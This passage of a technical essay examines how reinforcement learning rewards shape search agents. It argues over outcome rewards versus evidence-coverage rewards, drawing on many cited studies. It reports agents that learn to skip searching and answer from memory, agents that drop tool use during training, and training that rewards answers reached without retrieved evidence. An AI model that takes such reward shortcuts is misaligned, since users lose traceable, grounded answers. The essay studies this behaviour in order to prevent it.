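# Rewarding evidence coverage to stop search agents answering from memory

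## Search agents and answers from memory

A search agent is a language model that can query a search engine, read the results and then answer a question. Developers build search agents because a language model alone has no information about events after its training data ends and sometimes states falsehoods with confidence. Many developers now train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. One complete attempt, including its reasoning, searches, results and answer, is called a rollout.

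A program computes the simplest score, an outcome reward, from the final answer alone, so an agent can sometimes earn it without searching. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about which dynasty the father of Burma's 1171–1174 monarch belonged to. This is a multi-hop question, meaning that the answer depends on a chain of facts: the monarch was Naratheinkha, his father was Narathu, and Narathu belonged to the Pagan dynasty. In one rollout from the paper, the agent's first search returned passages titled Narathu, Naratheinkha and Saw Lu. Suppose the agent stops there and answers "Pagan dynasty", and in a second rollout it gives the same answer without searching because the model learned the relevant history during training. Both answers are correct, so both rollouts receive the same outcome reward.

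### The search loop

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that much later work follows. The model writes out its reasoning and, if it lacks a fact, writes a query between two markers. At the closing marker, the program pauses the model, sends the query to the search engine and pastes the results into the text. The model then continues from there and can reason about the results and search again. The loop ends when the model writes a marked answer or reaches a limit on the number of actions. If the model produces neither a usable query nor an answer, the program inserts a sentence telling it to rethink.

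*Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the same process more formally. At each step t, the agent either searches or answers, based on a history of the question, its earlier actions and the documents those actions returned. Every later query builds on what the earlier ones returned, so a bad early query harms the rest of the search.

Jin and colleagues train the model only on the text it wrote. They mask the retrieved passages so that it doesn't also learn to imitate the search results. In their prompt, they tell the model that it can answer directly if it needs no further outside knowledge, so a rollout with no searches is allowed. They kept the prompt loose to see what the model would learn without being pushed towards searching.

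### Parametric memory

Parametric memory is whatever a model can state from its trained weights, without looking anything up. Researchers measure it by asking the model questions with the search tool removed. Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) did this in *DeepStress* with questions from HotpotQA, a multi-hop set based on Wikipedia. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, answered 68.5% of them correctly, and the much smaller Search-R1 agent answered 32%. On BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions require long and persistent browsing, no system they tested scored above 2%.

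Rousseau and colleagues conclude that models cannot answer BrowseComp-Plus questions without documents, which looks too strong. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports a test of stronger models on BrowseComp, the benchmark that BrowseComp-Plus is derived from. With no tools and four tries per question, the best model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% correctly at least once. Stronger models and extra tries probably account for most of the difference between the two papers' results. *LiveBrowseComp* also introduces 335 new questions, each of which depends on a fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Without tools, every model stayed below 2% on these questions. How well an agent can answer from memory depends heavily on the model and the age of the facts.

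Agents rely on memory even while they search. In the trajectories that *LiveBrowseComp* analyses, more than half of the queries were built on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a retrieved document. When the experimenters deleted every supporting document but left the search tool working, the models scored 6.2% on average, compared with 26.1% when they had no search tool. Failed searches apparently led the agents to abandon answers they would otherwise have given.

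This complicates a result in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026). On 366 questions, agents that retrieved the key evidence answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for agents that did not. The paper treats the 2.2% as a bound on what agents can answer from memory. But an agent that has searched and found nothing is in a worse position than one that never searched, so the share agents can answer from memory could well be higher. The 2.2% is better evidence of how rarely an agent recovers after its searches fail.

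An answer from memory counts as a parametric shortcut only where the task calls for retrieved evidence. Recalling the capital of France is harmless, but customer support answers depend on current company rules and the customer's own records. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained a support agent for a referral programme. In early runs, the agent nearly stopped consulting the knowledge base and answered from memorised patterns. Wang and colleagues also saw agents skip the search tool after training on answer correctness alone, and they list this among the faults of that training.

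### The evidence set and evidence coverage

To reward an agent for finding evidence, someone first has to decide what it should have found. An evidence set is the group of passages or document sections that annotators, or an automatic pipeline, have marked in advance as necessary for a question. Evidence coverage, written q and also known as retrieval recall, is the fraction of that set which the agent retrieved:

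q = (items of the evidence set that the agent retrieved) / (items in the evidence set)

The Burma question has three evidence passages. One identifies the monarch from his reign, one names his father, and one gives the father's dynasty. The recorded search found all but the one naming the father, so q = 2/3, or 0.67. The rollout from memory has q = 0. The searching rollout may also have relied partly on memory, because without the passage linking son to father, the agent would have had to recall the link, guess it, or find it in a passage outside the evidence set.

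Researchers count different things as items. Huang and colleagues count sub-questions, and if a sub-question needs two passages, the agent gets credit only for finding both. Stoianov and colleagues count the relevant sections of the company's knowledge base, and set q to zero when a conversation needs no retrieval.

An agent can answer correctly without full coverage. Huang and colleagues show two rollouts on a question about where the historian Robert A. Rosenstone has been a professor. One agent needed three searches to find an introductory passage naming Caltech, and finished with q = 0.5. The other found that passage on its first search and a second annotated passage, about his career, on its second, finishing with q = 1. Both answered correctly, since the introductory passage contained the answer.

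Rewarding coverage also doesn't ensure that an agent uses what it finds, because coverage measures only the evidence it retrieves. *LiveBrowseComp* tracked evidence use in four models and found that a retrieved piece of supporting evidence appeared in the reasoning or the answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

### Two meanings of hallucination

One reason to have agents search is to reduce hallucination. Researchers use that word both for false statements and for statements, true or false, that the evidence in the model's context does not support.

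*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) turns these into two tests. Both split an answer into separate claims and compare each with a reference text. The faithfulness test flags the answer if the reference doesn't support at least one of the claims. The factual-correctness test flags it only if the reference contradicts a claim, or if a specific, checkable claim is untrue. An unsupported claim may still be true, so the faithfulness test can flag an answer that contains nothing false.

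The answer "Pagan dynasty", given from memory, is factually correct but not faithful, because the agent retrieved nothing that supports it. A correct answer from memory is therefore a hallucination only in the sense that it is unfaithful. Extrinsic hallucination is an older term for additions that a source neither supports nor contradicts, and the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes that these are often accurate.

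A model can also be wrong while staying faithful to a misleading source, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out. Rousseau and colleagues replaced the search engine with a program that writes documents to specification. The Search-R1 agent gave a confident wrong answer in 19.5% of runs when the documents were accurate, and in 89.5% when every document contained severe factual errors. The scoring did not check whether each wrong answer came from the documents, but the size of the increase suggests that most of them did. An agent that searches diligently and relies on what it finds can therefore do well on faithfulness and still mislead its user.

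Readers of published hallucination figures therefore need to check how each study defines hallucination. Rousseau and colleagues classify each completed answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention, which captures false statements but ignores whether evidence supports the answer. Stoianov and colleagues report the share of text answers that a language-model judge flags for an unsupported claim, a distortion or contradiction of the evidence, or a breach of the response rules. This is mostly the second meaning of hallucination, with rule-breaking added. When they compared the judge with human quality assessors, the two disagreed on 291 of 1,025 answers. Of those disagreements, 67 concerned additions that were unsupported by the agent's evidence but benign by the assessors' criteria.

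During training, the same paper uses a finer measure called grounding precision (p), the share of an answer's factual claims that the agent's retrieved evidence supports. The rollout from memory has p = 0, even though its answer is correct.

### Scoring the answer

Most training runs on short factual questions use one of two outcome rewards. One is answer exact match (EM), which is 1 if the agent's answer equals a reference answer after normalisation, and 0 otherwise. Normalisation removes trivial differences in capitalisation and punctuation, and often in articles.

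Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Its precision is the share of words in the agent's answer that also occur in the reference, its recall is the share of words in the reference that also occur in the answer, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "Pagan dynasty" and the agent writes "the Pagan dynasty of Burma". Ignoring "the", the answer has four words, two of which match, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67, while EM is 0. Over the same 3,197 questions, the agent that Huang and colleagues trained on outcome reward alone averaged 51.25% on F1 and 39.22% on EM. Neither measure depends on whether the agent searched.

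Stoianov and colleagues apply the same F1 formula to different quantities: grounding precision and the share of a human operator's verified claims that the agent's reply reproduces. They call this share "coverage", but it describes the reply. They track evidence coverage separately as q.

### From reward to learning signal

A reward changes the model only by way of the training algorithm. The common choice for search agents is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several rollouts for the same question and scores each against the others. For rollout i with reward r_i, the advantage is

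A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage raises the probability of everything the model wrote in that rollout, both the queries and the answer, and a negative advantage lowers it. Here is an imagined group of four rollouts on the Burma question, with EM as the reward.

| Rollout | Behaviour | q | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
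| A | searches | 0.67 | Pagan dynasty | 1 | +1 |
| B | answers from memory | 0 | Pagan dynasty | 1 | +1 |
| C | searches | 0.33 | Konbaung dynasty | 0 | −1 |
| D | searches until it reaches the action limit | 0.67 | none | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are 0.5/0.5 = +1 and −0.5/0.5 = −1. Some implementations, including Huang and colleagues', divide by the sample standard deviation, which is 0.58 here, so the advantages become ±0.87 with the same signs.

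Three of these rollouts searched, and only one of them answered correctly. Rollout B answered correctly from memory, so the update favours skipping the search on this question, although no one intended to reward that. If rollout B had recalled the wrong dynasty, its advantage would have been negative and the update would have favoured searching. Outcome reward therefore teaches an agent to search only to the extent that its answers from memory are wrong.

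Now suppose all four rollouts answer "Pagan dynasty". Every reward is 1, which is also the mean, so every advantage is 0. (A tiny constant in the denominator avoids dividing zero by zero.) The group's answers therefore provide no learning signal, and the difference between q = 0.67 and q = 0 goes unused. The same happens when all four are wrong, even if one found most of the evidence.

Ties like these are common. Huang and colleagues sampled 768 groups of five rollouts from short training runs and found 332 (43%) in which every answer had the same score. In 183 of those groups, every rollout scored zero. The runs already included some credit for retrieval, so the share of ties may differ under pure outcome reward.

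Adding a coverage reward breaks some of these ties. With a reward weight α of 0.25, the total reward for rollout A becomes 1 + 0.25 × 0.67 = 1.17, while rollout B stays at 1. This rewards the agent for searching even when it could answer from memory, but with a large enough weight, a wrong answer with good coverage would earn more than a right answer from memory.

### Three positions on the reward

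Researchers disagree about whether rollouts A and B should earn the same reward. Jin and colleagues reward only the answer and let the agent learn when searching helps. Wang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues also reward the retrieval of evidence, arguing that a correct answer is too sparse a signal to teach good searching. Other methods reward the use of evidence and allow a direct answer when a search would add nothing. Examples that Huang and colleagues describe include HiPRAG, which evaluates whether searches were necessary, and STAMP, which credits the action that first found a piece of cited evidence.

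The choice between them depends partly on what an agent is for, since a support desk needs traceable answers more than a trivia quiz does. Much of the choice depends on empirical questions: whether coverage rewards change how agents search, whether they reduce hallucination in either sense, how heavily they can be weighted before they distort the answers, and how reliably a program can recognise the right evidence when the agent finds it.

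## The case for rewarding only the final answer

The outcome-only approach dates largely from Search-R1 in 2025, and much of the later work on search agents either adopts or disputes it. Jin and colleagues rewarded the agent only for an exact match (EM) with the correct answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with about seven billion parameters, on a mixture of single-fact and multi-hop questions. Across seven question sets, the trained agent averaged 0.431 on EM. An instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 0.304 when a program ran one search and added the results to its prompt, and the base model scored 0.276 after reinforcement learning with no search engine. The agent searched more as training went on, although it was not directly rewarded for searching.

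They rewarded only the final answer for practical reasons. Rewards for intermediate steps add complexity, and it was an open question whether training needed them. They didn't train a second neural network to grade rollouts because language models in large-scale reinforcement learning are sensitive to the form of the reward, and because retraining the grader takes extra compute. They also left out a reward for correct formatting, since their model already followed the format. Masking the retrieved text was important, however, because average EM fell from 0.431 to 0.343 without it.

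Rewarding only the final answer leaves the agent free to choose how it finds that answer. An evidence set records only one route, chosen in advance by an annotator. If an agent finds a shorter route, as one did when an introductory passage named Rosenstone's employer, a coverage reward gives it a lower score for an equally good answer. An outcome reward also works for any question with a checkable answer, including questions about the live web, where nobody has marked the relevant passages.

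There is also the risk of rewarding the wrong thing. *Goodhart's law* is the usual name for this: a measure that people optimise tends to stop tracking what they wanted from it. *OASES* (2026) raises a version of the worry about search agents, noting that extra rewards for the search process can have targets that deviate from the final task. Its own process reward is built to avoid this. Let γ_t be a score for how well the question can be answered from what the agent has gathered by step t. Each search earns the gain

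g_t = γ_t − γ_(t−1)

and over T searches the gains add up to γ_T − γ_0. If the scores run 0, 0.2, 0.2, 1, the three searches earn 0.2, 0 and 0.8, for a total of 1. An agent can't increase the total by collecting documents that leave the question no more answerable. This is a process reward, but it accepts the main premise of the outcome-only position, which is that searching has value only through the answer.

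Most developers seem to have accepted that premise in practice. *ARBOR* (2026), which proposes a process reward, describes reinforcement learning for search agents as relying almost exclusively on outcome reward plus a penalty for bad formatting.

### When searching pays

If the argument is right, an agent trained on answers alone should search when searching helps and stop when it doesn't. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested this fairly directly in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, a follow-up to Search-R1 with the same lead author. They trained the same base model with each of four search engines over the same Wikipedia corpus. One returned random passages, and another, BM25, matched keywords. The other two used approximate and exact versions of E5, which matches queries to passages by meaning.

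With random passages, the agent quickly learned to stop searching. With BM25, it searched more and more, making up for weak results with extra queries, and with E5 it settled on a moderate number of searches. Average EM was 0.241 with random passages, 0.352 with BM25, and 0.379 and 0.430 with the two versions of E5. The agent given random passages was right to stop searching, because its searches returned nothing useful. Its scores, 0.241 on average and 0.494 on the trivia set TriviaQA, are therefore roughly what it could achieve from memory.

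The incentive is limited, though, because it depends entirely on accuracy. Searching lowered the agent's reward when the engine returned random passages, because such passages can mislead it. Empty pages would do much less harm, and the reward doesn't penalize searches, so the agent would have little reason to stop searching and its operator would keep paying for useless calls. An agent also loses no reward by skipping a search that would only confirm what it remembers. Wang and colleagues begin their objection to outcome-only training with agents that skipped their searches.

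An agent must also search successfully at least sometimes before the reward can favour searching. In the follow-up, Jin and colleagues tried a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which rarely managed to call the search engine early in training. It learned slowly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate expected reward, and reached 0.344. Training collapsed with GRPO, and the model scored 0.100. The general-purpose Qwen model reached 0.434 with PPO and 0.420 with GRPO. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasoning model's weak instruction-following, since a model that can't format a query never gets a result to learn from.

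They found that a reward for correct formatting helps with this if its size is right. A small reward had little effect, and a very large one led the model to overfit to the format. A correct, well-formatted answer earned 1. When a wrong but well-formatted answer earned 0.2, the average score of a three-billion-parameter base model rose from 0.303 to 0.389 under PPO. With 0.4, the average for the seven-billion-parameter base model rose from 0.350 to 0.420 under GRPO. Results were mixed for models already tuned to follow instructions. "Only the final answer" is slightly too strict a description of this position, because many people who take it also reward correct formatting, though not evidence.

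### Adding a reward for retrieval

The follow-up also tested a reward for retrieval with two adjustable amounts, λ_f for correct format and λ_r for useful retrieval.

| Final answer | Format | Retrieved text contains the reference answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | makes no difference | 1 |
| correct | incorrect | makes no difference | 1 − λ_f |
| wrong | correct | yes | λ_f + λ_r |
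| wrong | correct | no | λ_f |
| wrong | incorrect | makes no difference | 0 |

At λ_r = 0.1, the retrieval reward lowered average EM in three of four comparisons. Under PPO, the smaller model fell from 0.389 to 0.340 and the larger from 0.434 to 0.419. Under GRPO, the larger model fell from 0.420 to 0.410 and the smaller rose from 0.382 to 0.385. Performance got worse as λ_r increased. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model already learns to write good queries from the outcome reward, because finding relevant text leads to correct answers, and that rewarding the retrieval of a fixed string may constrain the search too tightly.

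This is weaker evidence against coverage rewards than it first appears. The retrieval reward applies only when the answer is wrong. In the Burma example, rollout A searched and rollout B answered from memory, but both were correct, so both would still get a reward of 1. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether rewarding evidence would discourage correct answers from memory. The retrieval reward also depends only on finding the answer itself, not the rest of the chain. A passage naming the monarch's father would get no reward unless it also contained the words "Pagan dynasty". I take the result as a warning that a plausible retrieval bonus can easily fail to help, not as a test of evidence coverage.

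### Four training methods under the same conditions

Published training methods tend to differ in their corpus, data and prompts as well as their rewards, which makes their scores hard to compare. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) rebuilt four methods in one codebase with the same GRPO objective. They trained each method on the same 9,000 multi-hop questions and tested it on 4,125 questions from five sets.

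The outcome-only method was Search-R1's, which assigns the same advantage to everything the model writes in a rollout. The other three methods try to identify which steps deserve credit. GiGPO finds similar states in different rollouts and compares what the agents did next. Tree-GRPO splits a rollout partway through and compares the branches. IGPO measures the probability the model assigns to the reference answer after each search, and rewards any increase.

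The table gives average EM as a percentage. Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned the Hermes format for calling tools before this training. The Search-R1 format instead uses markers explained in the prompt.

| Model | Tool format | Outcome only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Hermes | 49.49 | 47.23 | 49.12 | 44.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hermes | 45.20 | 44.58 | 33.77 | 41.81 |
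| Qwen3-8B | Search-R1 | 42.40 | 45.44 | 42.87 | 44.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | 39.60 | 41.21 | 38.13 | 41.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Search-R1 | 45.52 | 43.54 | 29.70 | 40.53 |

The outcome-only method came first in three of the five settings, twice by less than a point. It came last in another, three points behind GiGPO. Changing the tool format on Qwen3-8B moved its score by seven points, more than any change of method on that model. None of three more elaborate methods reliably beat it, though these results don't establish that outcome reward is best. A process reward can also fail badly, as IGPO did when it scored 29.70 on the base model. Zhao and colleagues think the weaker model's probability estimates were too noisy to guide it.

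Of the three process methods, GiGPO and Tree-GRPO use the final answer to judge individual steps, and IGPO rewards progress towards that answer. None of them rewards an agent for the share of annotated evidence it finds, so the comparison is only indirectly relevant to coverage rewards. It weakens the general assumption that more detailed feedback on the search must produce better answers.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the quality of search queries before and after training, using 2,000 further questions with annotated supporting documents. At each search in a trained agent's rollout, they gave the same search history to the untrained model and asked it for the next query. The outcome-trained agent's queries retrieved 37.23% of the supporting documents, compared with 41.73% for the untrained model's. By this measure, training on answers apparently made the agent slightly worse at writing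 queries. But the comparison is between individual queries from a shared history, so it doesn't show whether the agent's total evidence coverage fell during training.

The trained agent's results also overlapped less with earlier ones (4.20%, compared with 7.87%). These two findings may be connected. If a query gets credit for a supporting document that an earlier search already found, an agent that avoids repeats will score lower on recall even if it finds the same documents.

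Better recall didn't obviously lead to better answers either. GiGPO's queries recalled 49.58% of the supporting documents, over twelve points more than the outcome-trained agent's, but its EM on these questions was slightly lower, at 63.50 against 63.98. GiGPO also averaged fewer searches, 1.67 against 2.00, so its advantage in total evidence was probably smaller than its per-query advantage. IGPO had the highest EM, 66.08, with three searches per question and about 40% overlap. Someone who cares only about answers could reasonably accept that redundancy.

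### Rewarded answers without evidence

The same study contains some of the clearest evidence that outcome reward can reinforce answering from memory. Zhao and colleagues started with Wiki-18, the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that Search-R1 and many later projects use as their corpus. They checked it against the supporting documents annotated in three multi-hop question sets and found 295,331 of them missing. Of their 9,000 training questions, 3,321 depended on evidence that the agent could not retrieve.

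These questions would be harmless if every rollout failed, because every advantage would be zero. But the outcome-trained agent answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once. For 831 of these, every rollout was correct, so there was again nothing to learn from. The remaining 866, about a tenth of the training set, had both correct and wrong answers. In those groups, training reinforced the correct rollouts, which had reached the answer without the annotated evidence. The other three methods had between 698 and 890 such groups, so their step-level credit didn't remove the problem.

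Not all of those correct answers came from memory. Another passage in the corpus may contain the fact, and an agent can guess the answer to a two-option question. Zhao and colleagues say only that the signals may largely reflect correct guesses from memory. Still, the 866 groups show how the shortcut can enter training without anyone designing a reward for it.

When Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents and retrained, average EM rose by two to six points. They conclude that the corpus matters more than the choice of algorithm. That conclusion is slightly too broad, since the methods in the table differ by nearly five points on Qwen3-8B with the Hermes format and by almost sixteen on the Qwen2.5 base model. It holds for the three closest methods on Qwen3-8B, which are within 2.3 points of each other.

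The repair helped because it let the agent learn to search better from the same reward. When the evidence for a question is missing, even a perfect query fails, so whether a rollout is correct depends mostly on memory or luck, and no algorithm can learn good searching from that question. Once the documents are there, a good query can lead to a correct answer, and the reward starts to favour it.

To check this explanation, Zhao and colleagues removed the questions with missing evidence and trained on the rest with each corpus. The differences between the corpora shrank to between 0.22 and 1.03 points, and two of the four methods did slightly better with the original corpus. So the missing documents caused the gap. They may have done so by rewarding guesses or by wasting over a third of the training questions, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. The wasted questions probably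 matter a good deal. With the repaired corpus, the outcome-only agent scored 46.09 when trained only on the remaining questions, but 49.49 in the main comparison, which seems to use all 9,000.

This gives defenders of outcome reward a decent reply to the charge that it teaches agents to answer from memory. In this case the training environment was broken, and repairing it improved the results with no change to the reward. A coverage reward would also have worked poorly on the same questions, because q is zero for every rollout if none of the evidence set is in the corpus. The reply doesn't apply to questions that an agent could answer either by searching or from memory, since outcome reward is the same for both even after the corpus is repaired.

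### Partial credit for answers

Another complaint about outcome reward is that its feedback is sparse, since most groups tie at zero when most answers are wrong. Supporters can respond by giving answers partial credit, which needs no evidence annotation. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.5-0.8B in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*. They compared exact match, token F1, and token F1 with a minimum reward of 0.1 for well-formed output, training with three random seeds for each.

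At 180 training steps, the last point that all nine runs reached, the exact match reward produced the lowest exact match (EM) score for every seed. Its EM averaged 0.271, against 0.305 for the F1 reward and 0.307 for F1 with the minimum. All three averages were far above the untrained model's 0.092, and the best run reached 0.352. A full run cost roughly $120 to $140 in rented computing. A small team can afford that, which is part of the attraction of a reward that needs only questions and answers.

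Jayadas and colleagues suspect that ties explain the result, because F1 can give two wrong answers different scores when one shares a word with the reference. They didn't record how often groups tied, so this remains a guess. On multi-hop questions, the exact-match agents also failed to finish 22.8% of their rollouts, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the minimum. Among completed rollouts with two searches, the exact-match agents were the most accurate, so their main problem seems to have been failing to stop and answer.

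I wouldn't generalise far from three seeds and one small model. When runs continued beyond 180 steps, exact match came last for only two of the three seeds, so its poor results may partly reflect slower learning early in training. Jayadas and colleagues also cite an earlier study of larger models in which plain F1 did worse than exact match because the agents stopped giving answers. But if partial credit does help, sparse feedback is at least as much a reason to improve the answer score as to add a retrieval reward. None of the three rewards tested depends on evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how a coverage reward would have compared.

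### Questions that are hard to answer from memory

If outcome reward teaches a model to search only where memory fails, developers can train it on questions it usually can't answer from memory. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline for writing such questions. The pipeline aims to prevent four shortcuts. In one, called "prior-knowledge binding", the model names the answer before it has retrieved supporting evidence. The other three make the search too easy: one clue identifies the answer, one document supports several clues, or the question contains names and numbers that the agent can search for directly.

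To make memory less useful, the question writers start from obscure people, places and things, preferably ones without an English Wikipedia page. They then combine facts from several sources, leave out intermediate names and blur exact values, so that "1863" might become "the second half of the nineteenth century". A strong search agent attempts each draft question, and the writers revise the question if the agent names the answer before finding evidence.

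Deng and colleagues measured how often successful rollouts named the correct answer before it appeared in any search result. The rate was 12.7% with all the controls in place. As they removed the controls one by one, it rose to 26.1%, and the average number of searches fell from 92.3 to 30.7. The controls evidently make memory less useful, but even the full set doesn't eliminate early answers. Some of these may be guesses that the agent went on to verify, which is a good way to search.

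Training on the harder questions also produced a better agent. Deng and colleagues compared two training sets of 3,000 rollouts, both averaging 100 searches per rollout. An agent trained on existing open datasets scored 60.7 on BrowseComp, and one trained on their questions scored 63.9. The rate of early answers was 16.1% in the first set and 9.2% in the second. Less reliance on memory can't be the whole explanation, because an agent trained on a third set, with shorter searches, scored only 55.7 even though that set's early-answer rate was 8.7%.

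A larger obstacle to using this as a defence of outcome reward is that Deng and colleagues used no reinforcement learning. They used supervised fine-tuning to train their agents to imitate rollouts from a stronger model. Their results support using the questions for training, but don't show whether outcome reward on those questions would stop an agent answering from memory. Whether a fact is obscure also depends on the model, since a later model may have memorised what an earlier one had to look up. Even when a task depends on private or changing facts, an agent may not search, as Stoianov and colleagues found with their support agent.

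## The case for rewarding evidence coverage

People who favour coverage rewards argue that agents stop searching because the outcome reward gives a remembered answer as much credit as a researched one. Partial credit for answers doesn't change that, so developers who want evidence behind an answer have to reward the agent for finding it.

### The break-even point

A simple model of the agent's choice shows how large that reward has to be. Let m be the chance that the agent answers correctly from memory, and s the chance that it answers correctly after searching. With EM as the reward, answering directly earns m on average and searching earns s, so training favours searching only if s is greater than m.

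Now add a coverage reward with weight α, and let q be the coverage that the agent averages when it searches. A direct answer retrieves nothing and still earns m, while searching earns s + αq. Training then favours searching if

s + αq > m, or equivalently α > (m − s)/q

Suppose, for illustration, that m = 0.60, s = 0.55 and q = 0.5. Under an outcome reward, answering directly earns 0.05 more than searching. With the coverage reward, searching earns more if α exceeds 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. At α = 0.2, searching earns 0.65, compared with 0.60 for answering directly.

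The case for rewarding evidence coverage is strongest for facts the model knows well. If the model always remembers the answer, m is 1, and under an outcome reward searching can at best earn the same reward as answering from memory. Better search skills can't change that, so an agent that must produce evidence for things it already knows needs another incentive to search.

Under this formula, the worse an agent searches, the larger the weight it needs. With the same m and s, an agent that finds only a tenth of the evidence needs a weight above 0.5, so a weight that suits a trained agent may be too small for an untrained one. The model is also crude because it treats searching as a single yes-or-no choice and ignores how GRPO rescales rewards within each group.

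### Poor memory doesn't prevent the shortcut

The shortcut can appear even where a model knows little. It depends on whether m exceeds s, and an untrained agent can search so badly that even a poor memory does better.

*SIGHT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, that give rough values for m and s. The table shows averages over seven question sets.

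| Setup | Searches per question | EM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answer | 0 | 10.15 |
| Untrained, ReAct prompting | 2.91 | 2.64 |
| Untrained, Search-o1 prompting | 1.02 | 25.15 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 0 | 21.45 |
| Reinforcement learning with search (Search-R1) | 2.18 | 32.37 |

With ReAct, a standard prompt that alternates reasoning and tool calls, the agent searched nearly three times per question and was about a quarter as accurate as it was from memory. An outcome reward would therefore favour skipping the search. The accuracy gap is 0.075, so if the agent covered a fifth of the evidence (an assumed figure), a coverage reward would need a weight above 0.38 to offset it. With Search-o1, another prompting method, the same model scored 25.15%, and an outcome reward alone would favour searching. The prompt can therefore determine whether an outcome reward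 favours searching.

Some of the low scores probably reflect badly formatted answers rather than missing knowledge. The seven-billion-parameter version of the model scored 0.08% from memory in the same comparison, which is too low to be a fair measure of its knowledge. The incentive is the same either way, because a badly formatted answer scores zero under EM, just as a wrong one does.

The last two rows of the table suggest that the disadvantage of searching is temporary. After reinforcement learning, the agent with search beat the one without by eleven points. But an agent has to keep searching long enough during training to gain that advantage. If it stops too early, every rollout in a group answers from memory, and there are no searches left to compare. A coverage reward wouldn't help at that stage, because q would be 0 for every rollout.

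*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct skipped retrieval entirely and answered directly when it was trained without a preliminary stage that rewards searching. The paper mentions this in one sentence and gives no figures. Jin and colleagues' Qwen models learned to search without such a stage, so the problem evidently depends on the model.

An agent that is first taught to use a tool may still stop using it in later training. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), agents that answer questions about images were trained from a model that already knew how to call a visual tool. Early in training, the agent used the tool around 20% of the time. By 80 training steps this had fallen to about 2%, while accuracy rose steadily and eventually reached 59.2%. The break-even rule predicts this decline in tool use if the tool adds little to accuracy, and someone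 who cares only about answers could reasonably call the training a success.

Incentives don't explain every failure, however. Zhao and colleagues list several studies that trace training collapses to the optimisation itself. According to one, good and bad rollouts often contain similar tool calls, so updates against the bad ones also suppress correct behaviour. According to another, the cause is that outputs degenerate into a fixed template, whatever the question. If searching and accuracy fall together, these explanations fit better than the break-even rule, since an agent that switches to a more accurate shortcut should score higher.

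### Training on answers also improves recall

So far we have treated m as a fixed property of the model. Two studies from 2026 suggest that m rises when developers train on answer correctness, so a reward that doesn't account for answering from memory may also increase the incentive to do it.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three open models to answer factual questions without a search tool or written reasoning. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training set, so the models couldn't improve by memorising training answers. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 21.42% to 34.12% and Llama-3.1-8B from 30.15% to 46.39%.

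The training seems to make stored facts easier to recall rather than add new ones. A trained model often did as well in one or two attempts as the original did in 16 or 32, and the original could usually find the same facts within 256 attempts. For about 18% of the training questions, the original model never gave the correct answer in 128 attempts. Training on those questions alone still produced about 83% of the full gain, because the model occasionally answered correctly during training and the reward reinforced those answers.

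Something similar could happen in a search agent. If even a few of the correct answers to Zhao and colleagues' 866 questions with missing evidence came from memory, outcome reward would make the agent more likely to answer from memory again.

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found a smaller effect in a model that reasons before it answers. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA, again without search. Its EM rose from 36.5% to 63.6%, but much of that gain could come from learning to give the short answers that EM requires. Their more lenient measure uses a second model to extract one answer from the output, then checks whether that answer contains a reference answer. That score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. The right answer often appeared earlier in the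 trained model's reasoning, but the reasoning showed no obvious improvement.

In the illustrative example, raising m from 0.60 to 0.70 while s stays at 0.55 would triple the break-even weight, from 0.1 to 0.3. In practice s would probably rise too, since an agent that trains with a search tool gets better at searching and can use its improved recall to write queries. This fits the *SIGHT* results, in which the trained search agent still beat the model trained without search. Neither recall study gave the model a search tool, so it is still an inference that better recall leads to less searching.

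Neither study found a meaningful gain on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult factual questions. Outcome reward can't do much to strengthen recall when the model almost never produces the right answer. Answering from memory should therefore increase most on questions where the model sometimes recalls the answer, and least on obscure ones.

### Rewarding the search or what it finds

A developer who wants an agent to search more could add a bonus for using the search tool. This needs no evidence set, but the agent can earn the bonus with an empty or irrelevant query.

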